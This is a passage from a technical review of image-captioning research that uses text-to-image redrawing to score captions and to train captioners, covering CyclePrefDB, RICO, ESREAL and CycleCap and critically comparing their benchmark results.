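A score that rewards some guesses, as in the cup example, could still rank most real captions correctly. Researchers at first used redrawing only to score captioners, and later began to train models on those scores.

### Redrawing as a way to evaluate captions

Traditional caption metrics count the words and phrases that a caption shares with captions people wrote for the same image. Those reference captions are expensive, and a good caption may have few words in common with them. CLIPScore needs no reference captions because it compares CLIP's vector for the caption with its vector for the image. Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation* that models like CLIP represent images and texts too differently for such comparisons to be reliable, particularly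 for counts and spatial relations. Redrawing the image from its caption avoids this problem because the comparison is then between two images.

*A Novel Evaluation Framework for Image2Text Generation* (2024) grades a captioner by its round-trip score, which compares the features of the original image with those of the redrawn one. It also introduces a dataset of captions annotated by people, used to check the grades against human judgement. Image2Text2Image, which Bahng and colleagues name as the method most similar to their own, grades captioners the same way, using features from CLIP or the image model DINOv2.

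Cui and colleagues compare the two images in more detail. Their metric, CAMScore, measures pixel differences and overall similarity of content. It then runs an object detector on both images and matches up the objects, penalizing any that are missing from the redrawing. Two more measurements compare the position and depth of the matched objects, and a small neural network combines all five numbers into one score.

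On Flickr8k-Expert, a dataset in which experts rated captions from 1 to 4, CAMScore's rank correlation with the ratings was 55.6, where 100 is perfect agreement. CLIPScore reached 51.2, and PAC-S, a refined version of CLIPScore, reached 54.3. CAMScore's lead is small, and it doesn't show that redrawing works without human labels, because Cui and colleagues trained the network that combines the five numbers to predict human judgements.

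### How CyclePrefDB was built from 11 captioners

Bahng and colleagues used the redrawings to produce the preference labels. They started with about 7,600 high-resolution training images from Densely Captioned Images, a dataset of pictures with long descriptions. Eleven models captioned each image. They ranged from BLIP-2, an older model that writes only a few words, to four sizes of the newer InternVL2. Bahng and colleagues included older models so that their dataset would contain short and hallucinated captions as bad examples.

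The researchers used Stable Diffusion 3 to redraw the pictures and DreamSim scores to choose the preferred caption in each pair. Eleven captions per picture make 55 pairs, so 7,600 pictures could yield about 418,000 pairs. The dataset has 398,000, and the researchers filtered out duplicates and pairs with nearly equal scores before training.

The loop also ran from text, with summaries of the long descriptions as prompts. Four image generators drew each prompt three times. LLaVA-1.5-13B then described the twelve images, and Sentence-BERT compared each description with the prompt. This added 468,000 pairs of images rather than captions, bringing the full dataset, CyclePrefDB, to 866,000 pairs.

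The image generators accepted prompts of at most 77 tokens, so the captioners had to stop there, often in mid-sentence. A caption that began with the atmosphere of a scene could reach the limit before it described the details.

The project page of Bahng and colleagues shows eleven captions for a picture of a snowy town, with scores from 0.51 to 0.64. The highest-scoring caption came from the smallest InternVL2 model, while the largest InternVL2 model's caption scored 0.55. BLIP-2's caption, "a snowy street with people walking", scored 0.59, higher than seven much longer captions. Another caption that scored 0.59 placed the scene in "Lake Geneva, Switzerland". The generator would probably draw a similar street for another alpine town, so the score is a poor guide to whether the place name is right.

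### The reward model and its loss

Scoring a new caption by redrawing it means running an image generator each time, which is slow. Bahng and colleagues therefore trained CycleReward, a network that takes an image and a caption and outputs a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$. Its loss for caption pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{img} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

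where $y_w$ is the caption with the closer redrawing and $y_l$ is the other one. The formula uses the same model of pairwise choice as DPO, but here the reward is a separate network. If CycleReward gives the preferred caption 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the loss is about 0.37. With the two numbers exchanged, the loss would be about 1.17. Training therefore pushes the two rewards apart in the direction of the label.

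The loss for image pairs has the same form, with one prompt and two images. Bahng and colleagues trained one version of CycleReward on caption pairs, one on image pairs, and one on both, with the two losses weighted equally. Each version builds on BLIP, an existing network for images and text, and has 477 million parameters. Once trained, CycleReward doesn't require redrawing any images.

### Accuracy against benchmark labels

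The table gives pairwise accuracy, the percentage of pairs that a metric orders the same way as the benchmark's labels. DetailCaps-4870 tests how well a metric ranks detailed captions, and GenAI-Bench tests how well it ranks images generated from prompts. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward are reward models trained on human choices between generated images. VQAScore uses a vision-language model, here one with 11 billion parameters, to judge whether the image shows what the text describes.

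| Metric | DetailCaps-4870 | GenAI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Raw round-trip score | 56.46 | 52.52 |
| CycleReward, caption pairs | 58.02 | 53.49 |
| CycleReward, image pairs | 51.74 | 55.20 |
| CycleReward, combined | 60.50 | 55.52 |
| HPSv2 | 54.34 | 56.13 |
| PickScore | 51.01 | 57.05 |
| ImageReward | 50.70 | 56.70 |
| VQAScore (11B) | 50.24 | 64.13 |

The combined CycleReward beats VQAScore by about 10 points on detailed captions, with a network less than a twentieth of the size, but trails it by almost 9 points on generated images. The raw score for captions is calculated the same way as Image2Text2Image, so 56.46 is also that method's result with the generator and similarity metric that Bahng and colleagues chose.

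Only the GenAI-Bench figures measure agreement with human preferences, although Bahng and colleagues describe all of these figures that way. Three people rated each GenAI-Bench image, whereas the DetailCaps-4870 labels are average scores from GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The best result for redrawing is therefore agreement with AI judges. On GenAI-Bench, CycleReward scored slightly below all three reward models trained on human choices.

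The caption comparison also favours CycleReward in other ways. The three human-preference models were trained to choose between images for prompts that averaged only 19 to 36 tokens, not to judge long captions. Some of the test captions come from LLaVA-1.5, which also wrote captions for CyclePrefDB, so CycleReward may have been trained on captions similar in style to those it had to rank. In a separate check, the combined model's choices matched human ones about 65% of the time.

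### Why the trained model can beat the score it learned from

It may seem odd that CycleReward is more accurate than the labels it learned from. One reason is that a single redrawing depends on chance. Suppose that, across many possible redrawings, the better of two captions wins with probability $p$. If $d$ is the difference between the rewards for the better and the worse caption, the expected loss is

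$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d).$$

The expected loss is smallest when $\sigma(d) = p$, or $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that a single redrawing ranks the pair correctly and $d$ is the better caption's reward minus the worse one's. With $p = 0.7$, a single redrawing ranks the pair wrongly 30% of the time, but a reward model that learned the best value of $d$, about 0.85, would rank it correctly every time because $d$ is positive. No single pair appears often enough in CyclePrefDB for the network to learn its $p$ directly. The network has to use features that similar pairs share, and accidents of a single redrawing tend to average out.

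Chance doesn't seem to be the full explanation. When Bahng and colleagues averaged the raw score over several redrawings of each caption, accuracy on DetailCaps-4870 improved up to about five redrawings, then levelled off well below CycleReward's. Averaging can't remove errors that recur in every redrawing. For example, a generator may consistently draw birds in the centre, which would lower an accurate caption's score whenever the real bird is off to one side. CycleReward compares the caption directly with the original image, so it won't reproduce these errors unless the network can predict the generator's tendencies from those two inputs.

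BLIP probably helps too, since it already relates images to text before any training on preference pairs. But BLIP alone can't explain the results, because the version of CycleReward trained on image pairs starts from the same network and reaches only 51.74% on DetailCaps-4870.

Part of the improvement comes from extra data rather than from distillation. The raw score for captions reaches 56.46%, and CycleReward trained only on caption pairs reaches 58.02%, a like-for-like gain of about 1.6 points. The further rise to 60.50% required adding the image pairs, whose labels come from the loop in the other direction.

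A reward model can also learn shortcuts that a single score doesn't have. If captions from one captioner usually lead to closer redrawings, the model can raise its accuracy by recognising that captioner's style, whether or not a particular caption is true. The pairwise loss doesn't discourage this, because it depends only on how the model ranks the two captions, not on why.

### Changing only the labels

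ImageReward learned from ImageRewardDB, a set of 137,000 pairs of generated images that people had compared. In the most direct comparison with human labels, Bahng and colleagues used the same dataset and type of network but labelled the pairs by round trip. Their model scored 49.96% on DetailCaps-4870 and 54.58% on GenAI-Bench, while ImageReward scored 50.70% and 56.70%.

Human labels were better on both benchmarks, by 0.7 and 2.1 points. The gap is small for labels that required no new human work, which supports the claim that round-trip labels are a usable substitute when human ones are too expensive. CycleReward's much larger lead on captions can't come from its labels alone, since the same kind of label gave no such lead on ImageReward's data. The lead probably comes mainly from training on pairs of long captions.

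The study has no equivalent test for captions, which would require people to label the caption pairs in CyclePrefDB. That test would be more useful for vision-language models, because ImageRewardDB contains people's choices between images for a given prompt. Those choices may reflect beauty as well as accuracy, and the round trip does not measure beauty.

The procedure also relies indirectly on human judgement. DreamSim was trained on people's answers about which images looked alike, but replacing it with CLIP similarity, which uses no such answers, lowered accuracy on DetailCaps-4870 by only about 0.1 point. The generator learned what words mean from captioned images. CyclePrefDB therefore removes the need to label each new pair, but it still depends on data people made earlier.

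### Choosing the best of 250 captions

A reward model can improve captions without changing the captioner. In best-of-$N$ selection, the captioner writes $N$ captions for an image and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Using the raw score would require redrawing each image $N$ times, once from each caption, while CycleReward needs only the image and the captions as input.

Bahng and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-13B write 250 captions per image, varying the instruction and the randomness of the sampling. They tested the selected captions on DeCapBench and the detailed-captioning part of LLaVA-W, two benchmarks that score captions on correctness and how much of the image they cover. Selecting captions with CycleReward gave the largest overall improvement on both.

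The improvement on DeCapBench came from the combined CycleReward selecting much more detailed captions that were still mostly correct. VQAScore selected more accurate but much less detailed captions, and ImageReward had a similar tendency. This is expected of VQAScore, because it measures how confidently a vision-language model judges that the image matches the caption, which doesn't reward completeness. A caption like "a cat on a shelf" can score highly, and mentioning the cat's colour and the objects around it adds details that could lower the score.

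The two loops also led to different selections. The version of CycleReward trained on caption pairs did best on coverage, while the version trained on image pairs was among the best at avoiding hallucinations. A plausible explanation is that the loops hold different things fixed. Two captions of the same image are compared by how well the generator can redraw the image from them, which favours coverage. When two images share a prompt, the preferred one is the image whose description better matches that prompt, so the network learns to give low rewards when the text mentions things that the image lacks.

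Best-of-N selection is a hard test for a reward model because choosing the highest-reward caption out of 250 favours captions whose rewards are mistakenly high. The selected captions were still better on two benchmarks, which is some evidence that ordinary sampling does not easily produce captions that exploit CycleReward's errors. However, the captions came from an unchanged captioner that had not been trained to exploit them.

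### DPO with round-trip labels and with GPT-4V's labels

Bahng and colleagues then used the caption pairs to train a vision-language model, Qwen-VL-Chat, with DPO. They compared this with training on VLFeedback, a dataset of 399,000 pairs that GPT-4V labelled. The two datasets are almost the same size, but VLFeedback covers 82,000 varied instructions, including visual questions, reasoning and conversation, while the caption pairs in CyclePrefDB all come from requests to describe an image.

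| Benchmark | Before DPO | VLFeedback | CyclePrefDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCapBench, detailed captions | 26.47 | 28.03 | 30.63 |
| LLaVA-W, detailed captions | 61.67 | 69.17 | 70.00 |
| LLaVA-W, conversation | 73.10 | 76.39 | 74.13 |
| LLaVA-W, reasoning | 83.71 | 89.50 | 84.62 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination | 2.99 | 3.32 | 3.11 |
| MME, perception | 1460.2 | 1551.5 | 1485.7 |
| MME, cognition | 368.9 | 396.8 | 386.4 |

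Training on CyclePrefDB improved every score, including on tasks that its preference pairs don't cover. Bahng and colleagues call its results comparable or superior to VLFeedback's, which is fair for captions. On DeCapBench, CyclePrefDB gained 4.16 points and VLFeedback gained 1.56. VLFeedback did better on all five benchmarks that don't test detailed captions, and on reasoning it gained 5.8 points to CyclePrefDB's 0.9.

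The round trip therefore helped with detail more than with hallucination. Its gain on MMHal-Bench was 0.12, a little over a third of VLFeedback's 0.33. A gain of that size is weak evidence that the model makes fewer false statements, because the benchmark has so few questions and its grades also reward informative answers.

The datasets use different instructions, so it is hard to say how much of VLFeedback's lead comes from GPT-4V's judgement. MMHal-Bench consists of questions about images, and VLFeedback contains many such questions. A cleaner test would have GPT-4V label the caption pairs in CyclePrefDB and repeat the training. The existing results show that round-trip labels are competitive with AI labels for teaching detailed captioning, but not whether they are worse at teaching truthfulness or were only used with less varied tasks.

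Neither dataset consists of captions that Qwen-VL-Chat wrote during training. CyclePrefDB uses captions from eleven other models, so its caption pairs may differ in mistakes that Qwen-VL-Chat seldom makes. CycleCap avoids this mismatch by scoring the captions a model writes as it learns.

The only comparison with human labels in DPO training is for image generation. Bahng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 once on the image pairs of CyclePrefDB and compared it with a version trained on the 851,000 human-labelled pairs of Pick-a-Pic v2. On ten measures of how well the images followed their prompts, the round-trip version scored higher on six, lower on three and tied on one. Its largest lead was for texture, at 46.67 against 40.66. The version trained on human labels was better at drawing the right number of objects and slightly better on two sets of simpler or more general prompts.

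These results favour the round trip, which used about half as many pairs as Pick-a-Pic v2. But the benchmarks test whether an image matches its prompt, which the round trip also measures. People choosing between images for Pick-a-Pic could prefer one because it looked better, so a test of visual appeal might have come out differently.

### RICO corrects the caption instead of scoring it

A similarity score is a single number, so it can't show what is wrong with a caption. *RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the redrawing but replaces the score with a written correction. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator that accepts prompts longer than 77 tokens, draws a picture from the caption. GPT-4o then compares the redrawing with the original image and rewrites the caption to remove the differences.

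In their notation, with $v_0$ for the original image and $c_{i-1}$ for the current caption, one round is

$$c_i = R\big(T(c_{i-1}),\, v_0,\, c_{i-1}\big),$$

where $T$ is the image generator and $R$ is GPT-4o. The instructions ask GPT-4o to correct errors, clarify wording that misled the generator and add missing details. They list eight aspects to check, such as layout, colour and any text in the image, and require a written analysis before the new caption. Wang and colleagues normally run two rounds, since further rounds bring little improvement.

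For the beach photograph in the opening example, the redrawing would contain water and lack the rope. GPT-4o could detect both differences, check them against the original and correct the caption. It could ignore a difference in the umbrella's exact shape if no reasonable caption would specify it. DreamSim can't make this distinction for each image, so its score includes the difference.

Qwen2-VL's caption score rose from 42.0% to 59.0% on CapsBench, which uses questions and answers to test how accurate and complete a caption is. Accuracy on questions about relative position rose from 32.4% to 59.5%. On Amber, which tests for hallucination, the overall score rose only from 59.7 to 62.2. The scales differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but the pattern resembles that of CyclePrefDB. A weaker captioner, LLaVA-1.5, improved much more on Amber, from 44.7 to 59.7, perhaps because it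 made more mistakes that GPT-4o could recognise.

GPT-4o is itself a strong captioner, so the improvement could come mostly from its captioning ability rather than the redrawing. Wang and colleagues argue against this by applying RICO to GPT-4o's own captions, whose CapsBench score rose from 49.6% to 57.7%. They also compared a single round of RICO with edits by GPT-4o and by people on 100 images. RICO's captions had the highest overall accuracy, while people tended to miss small details.

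But the instructions account for part of the benefit. When Wang and colleagues removed the request for a written analysis, the CapsBench result fell from 59.0% to 50.4%. This 8.6-point drop is about half of the total gain over Qwen2-VL's original captions. Leaving out the advice on which aspects to check lowered the result to 54.3%. The redrawing therefore seems useful mainly when GPT-4o has detailed guidance for interpreting it.

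RICO takes a lot of compute because every caption needs repeated calls to both models. Wang and colleagues used it to produce training data for RICO-Flash, a captioner that needs less compute. For each image, they paired the original caption with the final corrected one, marked the correction as preferred, and trained Qwen2-VL on these pairs with DPO. They assumed the correction was better without checking each pair, because it had been better in most cases they examined.

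RICO-Flash scored 55.3% on CapsBench without redrawing any images, but its Amber score was only 0.9 points above the original model's. Training the model to imitate the corrected captions alone gave 51.2% on CapsBench, so the rejected captions also helped, most likely by showing the model its own omissions and errors next to the corrected text.

RICO also removes human labels, but it uses GPT-4o to judge which differences between the original and redrawn images matter. CyclePrefDB instead uses DreamSim, which applies the same measure of similarity to every picture. GPT-4o can ignore differences that no caption should be expected to prevent, but the corrected captions then depend on what GPT-4o can see. If it misreads the original image, an image redrawn from a caption with the same mistake may appear to confirm the error.

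## What happens when the redrawing score is the training reward?

CyclePrefDB and RICO use redrawings to build a dataset before training starts, but a redrawing can also supply a reward during training, for captions the model has just written. *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESREAL, an early system of this kind, which uses the redrawing to identify the wrong words in a caption. CycleCap (2026) gives the whole caption a single score, which makes training simpler but doesn't separate the caption's accurate words from its unsupported ones.

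### How ESREAL finds the wrong words

ESREAL redraws the image from the caption with SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator. It then uses Grounding DINO, a detector that finds the part of an image matching a phrase, to search the redrawing for the objects the caption names. The detector then searches the original photograph for the objects it found. If a caption says the dog is near water but the photograph shows none, the generator will probably still draw water. The detector then finds water only in the redrawing, and the word "water" gets a penalty of −1.

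An object that appears in both images may still have the wrong colour or shape. ESREAL compares the two regions with CLIP and gives the object's word $\tau$ the penalty

$$p_{att}(\tau) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(x_\tau, x'_\tau) - 1}{2},$$

where $x_\tau$ and $x'_\tau$ are the regions in the photograph and the redrawing. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a caption describes a green traffic light as red, and the word "light" gets −0.6.

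A third penalty applies to twenty words for position, such as "left" and "behind". In each image, ESREAL draws a line from the centre of one object to the centre of the other, then compares the directions of the two lines. The penalty is $(\cos\theta - 1)/2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. It is zero if the objects have the same arrangement in both images and −1 if they have swapped sides.

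These penalties alone would give the captioner a reason to say as little as possible. ESREAL therefore adds a reward at the last word, $r_{rec} = (\mathrm{sim}(x,x')+1)/2$, which measures the CLIP similarity of the complete images. The reward for word $a_t$, in a caption that ends at position $T$, is

$$r_t = \alpha\,(p_{obj} + p_{att} + p_{rel}) + (1-\alpha)\,r_{rec}\,[t=T] - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t|s_t)}.$$

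The bracket equals 1 at the last word and 0 elsewhere, and $s_t$ is the information available to the model when it picks the word. Kim and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.8, which gives the word penalties four times the weight of the whole-image reward. They train the captioner with PPO. A penalty counts against the word itself and, to a lesser degree, the words leading up to it, but not the words that follow.

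The generator's random starting noise could produce a bad picture from a good caption, so ESREAL draws four pictures per caption and combines their scores. To test the scoring, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 insert errors into captions written by people. ESREAL penalised the altered caption more than the accurate one in 78% of pairs, and the percentage rose with the number of redrawings. A mistake by the generator, the detector or CLIP can make ESREAL penalise the wrong word.

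### ESREAL reduced hallucinations, partly by saying less

Kim and colleagues trained three captioners on about 14,600 images from the Stanford Image Paragraph dataset, without using its captions. The first two result columns below compare the objects in each caption with a list of the objects in the image. The last column gives the number of hallucinations that GPT-4V found per caption on 200 test images.

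| Captioner | Captions naming an absent object | Share of real objects mentioned | Hallucinations per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64% → 43% | 45% → 42% | 2.06 → 1.52 |
| InstructBLIP | 48% → 35% | 36% → 34% | 2.42 → 1.49 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 67% → 62% | 44% → 44% | 2.51 → 2.32 |

Hallucinations fell for every captioner, though only slightly for mPLUG-Owl2. Kim and colleagues write that the captions also covered more of the image, but in their own figures coverage fell for two captioners and stayed level for the third. The drops in coverage are small compared with the fall in hallucinations, so shorter captions are unlikely to be the main reason hallucinations fell.

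The attribute penalty may explain the lost coverage. A drawing of an object almost never matches the photograph perfectly, so even a correct mention usually incurs a penalty. In Kim and colleagues' examples, "man" is penalized by 0.2 and "train" by 0.3, although the mistakes they point out are a tennis racket and the word "left". When they removed the whole-image reward, the captioner wrote very little, which avoided penalties. InstructBLIP's CIDEr score, which measures overlap with human captions, fell from 7.85 to 3.83.

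They also ran the opposite test, keeping the whole-image reward and removing all the word penalties. InstructBLIP then averaged 2.26 hallucinations per caption, compared with 2.42 before training and 1.49 with the full system. The whole-image reward alone achieved about a sixth of the improvement. The test directly measures what the word penalties add, but only for one captioner judged by one AI model.

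The choice of training images also mattered. Kim and colleagues trained InstructBLIP on 32,000 images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested it on the same Stanford images as before. The share of captions naming an absent object fell only from 48% to 45%, and coverage stayed at 36%.

### CycleCap uses one score per caption

Krestenitis and colleagues leave out the detector and the word penalties. They train the captioner with GRPO on eight captions per image, using the DreamSim scores of the redrawings as rewards. The frozen generator is Stable Diffusion 3 in most experiments.

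The generator uses a fixed random seed, so all eight redrawings start from the same noise. Otherwise, two identical captions could receive different rewards. But with only one seed, it is uncertain whether a caption would do as well with different noise. ESREAL's four redrawings reduce that uncertainty.

The captioner's instructions are to write a detailed, accurate caption from which an image generator could recreate the picture. They list what to include, such as the colours and materials of objects, layout, lighting, camera angle, artistic style and any visible text. The reward measures only the similarity between the original image and the recreated one, so the request for accuracy appears only in the instructions.

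Training used about 83,000 COCO images without their captions. At eight captions per image, that makes roughly 660,000 redrawings, about eight times as many as CyclePrefDB needed for its captions. Training on two A100 GPUs took from 270 GPU-hours for a 1-billion-parameter model to 430 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

In CycleCap, Krestenitis and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained only small additions to the model's other layers. The training can therefore change which visual details a captioner reports and how it describes them, but it can't add details the encoder doesn't capture.

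### One training step for the beach photograph

Take the photograph of the dog under the yellow umbrella, and suppose the captioner writes four captions with these invented rewards:

| Caption | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "A brown dog on a beach." | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| "A brown dog lies under a yellow umbrella beside a rope." | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| "A dog lies near the water." | 0.58 | −1.17 |
| "A brown dog lies under a yellow umbrella beside a rope on the first day of summer." | 0.70 | 0.83 |

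The mean reward is 0.65 and the sample standard deviation is 0.06, so the first caption's advantage is −0.03/0.06, or −0.50. (The sample standard deviation divides the sum of squared differences by three, one less than the number of captions. Some versions of GRPO divide by four, which would make these advantages about 15% larger.)

Nothing in the photograph supports "on the first day of summer", and the example assumes that the phrase, like the clause about the mother's gift in the cup example, doesn't change the redrawing. At the start of an update, before clipping has any effect and leaving out the divergence penalty, the gradient of the GRPO loss is

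$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\,|\,x, y_{i,<t}),$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is word $t$ of caption $i$ and $y_{i,<t}$ is the text before it. The advantage $A_i$ has no index for the word. Training therefore raises the probability of "summer" with the same weight of 0.83 as "umbrella" and "rope". It also lowers the probability of the true words "a dog lies" in the third caption with the same weight as that of "near the water".

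*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this happens whenever the reward depends only on the finished output. GRPO can learn which outputs are better, but it has no signal for which words made them better. *Zoom-Zero* (2025) gives an example from video question answering, where the reward combines a correct answer with finding the right moment in the video. One response misses the moment completely but gets a small positive advantage, so training reinforces all of its words, including those that give the wrong time.

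Comparing several captions recovers some of the missing information. Adding up the advantages of the captions that contain a word gives a rough guide to the effect on that word. The sum is 1.67 for "rope", −1.17 for "water" and zero for "dog", which appears in all four. "Summer" gets 0.83 because it happens to appear in a good caption, but in another group it might appear in a bad one and get a negative sum. If the word never affects the redrawing, these positive and negative sums should roughly cancel over thousands of images.

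So giving every word the same advantage doesn't systematically teach the captioner to mention the first day of summer, nor does it teach the captioner to stop mentioning it. Unsupported statements might still become more common if they tend to accompany useful detail.

ESREAL would penalise the false word "water" directly and leave the true words of the third caption mostly alone. But it probably wouldn't penalise the other false word, "summer", either, because its detector has to find something in the redrawing before it can flag it as missing from the photograph. Word penalties correctly target errors that the generator draws, but they don't help with errors that leave the drawing unchanged.

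The number of captions per image also affects what GRPO can learn. With two, the advantages are always 0.71 and −0.71, whether the rewards differ by 0.01 or by 0.30, so the captioner learns only which caption was better, as it would from a DPO pair. When trained with two captions per image, CycleCap gained almost nothing on CapsBench but kept most of its improvement on CAPability, another captioning benchmark.

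### Comparison with CyclePrefDB and RICO

Krestenitis and colleagues compared CycleCap with RICO-Flash and with DPO on the caption pairs from CyclePrefDB, starting from Qwen2-VL-7B each time. CompreCap measures how completely a caption covers an image's objects, their attributes and their relations. CAPability tests both correctness and thoroughness.

| Training | CompreCap | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal-Bench |
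|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.73 | 70.47 | 74.17 | 3.85 |
| DPO on CyclePrefDB | 62.03 | 70.59 | 74.27 | 3.95 |
| RICO-Flash | 62.93 | 68.83 | 75.30 | 3.92 |
| CycleCap, Stable Diffusion 3 | 63.06 | 72.95 | 76.38 | 4.02 |
| CycleCap, FLUX.1-dev | 63.64 | 73.73 | 77.25 | 4.02 |

CycleCap had the highest score on all four benchmarks, without using GPT-4o's corrections or captions from eleven other models. With Stable Diffusion 3, it improved on all nine kinds of detail that CAPability tests. The largest gain was in artistic style, from 74.37 to 80.20. This makes sense because the reward compares whole pictures, and one word such as "watercolour" can change an entire redrawing. The score for counting objects rose from 60.67 to 65.12, while the score for colour, already high, rose by only 0.7.

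The table overstates the advantage of rewards over preference pairs, because CycleCap trained on about 83,000 images and the CyclePrefDB pairs cover fewer than 8,000. In a fairer test, Krestenitis and colleagues trained CycleCap on the CyclePrefDB images and gave DPO eight pairs per image. CycleCap scored higher than DPO on all four benchmarks, with 62.33 against 61.78 on CompreCap, 71.89 against 71.11 on CAPability, 74.47 against 74.41 on CapsBench, and 4.01 against 3.95 on MMHal-Bench.

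CycleCap stayed ahead, but by only 0.06 points on CapsBench, so much of its lead in the main comparison comes from using more images. That is still an advantage of the method, since adding an image requires no new captions from other models. The hallucination score was almost the same with the small image set (4.01) as with the large one (4.02).

CycleCap can also be applied after preference training. Applied to RICO-Flash, it raised the CompreCap score from 62.93 to 63.85 and the CapsBench score from 75.30 to 77.72. The MMHal-Bench score reached 4.01, about the same as with CycleCap alone, and Krestenitis and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may not improve that score much further.

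### Results across four models

Krestenitis and colleagues report better captioning and less hallucination in all four models they trained. The smaller Qwen2-VL-2B improved from 59.35 to 62.09 on CompreCap, twice the 7B model's gain, but only from 3.63 to 3.71 on MMHal-Bench, half the 7B model's gain. As with CyclePrefDB and RICO, the round trip helped more with omissions than with ungrounded statements.

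CycleCap also tests its models on general visual understanding, which it doesn't train them for. HallusionBench consists of questions designed to expose hallucinations and visual illusions, while MMBench and MMStar test a broader range of abilities.

| Model | HallusionBench | MMBench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 47.21 → 49.31 | 70.51 → 71.41 | 52.31 → 52.00 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 50.68 → 51.10 | 71.08 → 71.97 | 43.34 → 43.70 |
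| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.51 → 56.04 | 77.57 → 78.75 | 56.01 → 55.04 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 57.93 → 58.88 | 78.30 → 78.81 | 57.28 → 58.18 |

Most of the changes are small, and Krestenitis and colleagues reasonably conclude that CycleCap doesn't damage a model's general abilities. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on HallusionBench fell by 1.47 points. The other three models improved, so the drop may be chance. Still, it means that better captions don't guarantee fewer hallucinations when the same model answers questions.

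### How far to trust the numbers

The evidence on hallucination is weak. MMHal-Bench is so small that the 7B model's gain of 0.17 could come from about five answers changing from "hallucinated" to "clean", and CycleCap's lead of 0.07 over DPO in the main comparison could come from two such changes.

Captioning scores are also hard to compare between studies. In RICO's evaluation, RICO-Flash beat Qwen2-VL by 13 points on CapsBench. Krestenitis and colleagues measured much higher scores for both models and a gap of only about 1 point. Different instructions to the captioners or a different AI judge might explain the discrepancy. Either way, the measured benefit of a training method can depend heavily on how a study sets up the benchmark.

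Caption length is a lesser worry. Krestenitis and colleagues did not hold it fixed, but they measured it on CompreCap. The 7B model's captions averaged 385 tokens both before and after training, and the 2B model's captions covered more despite shrinking slightly, from 209 tokens to 203, so longer captions can't explain those gains. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B's captions grew by 13%, from 176 tokens to 199, and some of its improvement in coverage may come from the added length.

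No independent group appears to have repeated the training. Two other captioning papers, *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) and *Re³Cap* (2026), describe redrawing rewards as earlier work but use different training signals. *Re³Cap* starts from images and texts that a search engine retrieves. It also claims that captioners trained by reinforcement learning still lag behind those trained on example captions.

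### Cheaper rewards and finer credit

Later work has mostly changed what the reward compares. In *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026), the model has to find a described region again instead of redrawing it, but every word of a description still gets the same advantage. *CyCLeGen* (2026) also uses GRPO in a loop and trains both halves of the loop.

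A captioner can also be rewarded without redrawing the image. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) compares representations of the caption and the image, and uses no reference captions. Its GRPO version had the highest recall of the methods it tested, meaning its captions covered the most content. This reward avoids redrawing, the step that takes the most computation in CycleCap, so redrawing is worth using only if it has some other benefit, such as better treatment of layout or counts. Comparing the two rewards on the same captioner and images would show whether it does.

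*CapRL* (2025) notes that captioners exploit weaknesses in learned reward models by becoming wordy or very brief, as ESREAL's captioner did without its whole-image reward. Its successor, *CapRL++* (2026), adds a reward for suitable length. CycleCap has no explicit length reward, and its results suggest that the 2B and 7B models didn't need one.

Other researchers have tried to divide the credit within an output. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that give each segment or token its own advantage. *SCOPE* (2026), which trains a model to write prompts for image generators, keeps one advantage per prompt but gives all the words about the same object or relation a shared weight in the loss. *ASTERISM* (2026), which deals with questions about several images, checks how probable each token is when the model sees only one image and moves credit towards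 tokens that are hard to predict from a single image.

The most direct approach for captions is to judge each claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) has an AI judge list the differences between a caption and a reference caption, then check each difference against the image. The method combines the errors into a single reward, so the reward still doesn't show the captioner which claim was wrong. It also needs reference captions and a judge, both of which the redrawing reward was meant to avoid.

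*ZoomCap* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines claim checking with redrawing in a test called FactCycle. A language model splits a caption into claims, and AI judges check each claim once against the photograph and once against the redrawing. Shi and colleagues ran the test on 250 images to compare captions from their own system, also called ZoomCap, with two published caption sets.

| Captions | Claims true of the photograph | Claims visible in the redrawing | Similarity of the two images |
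|---|---|---|---|
| ZoomCap | 93.8% | 92.3% | 0.696 |
| ScaleCap | 88.9% | 93.6% | 0.620 |
| ShareGPT4V | 81.4% | 95.7% | 0.566 |

The share of claims that the generator drew ranks the three sets of captions in exactly the wrong order. Shi and colleagues point out that the generator can also draw false claims, and that short captions are easier to draw completely. The similarity between the original and redrawn images, which is closer to what CycleCap rewards, ranks the sets correctly. But it may reflect detail more than truth, because ZoomCap's captions also contain the most claims.

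FactCycle also gives some idea of how many false claims a redrawing reward could catch. In the ShareGPT4V captions, 18.6% of claims were false, and 16.6% were both false and visible in the redrawing. (The two percentages use slightly different sets of claims.) Most of the errors therefore appeared in the redrawing, where a comparison with the photograph might detect them. For ZoomCap, whose captions were more accurate, the figures were 6.2% and 3.4%, so close to half of the errors were missing from the redrawing. These figures exclude claims that the judges could not settle from a picture, which would probably include "the first day of summer".

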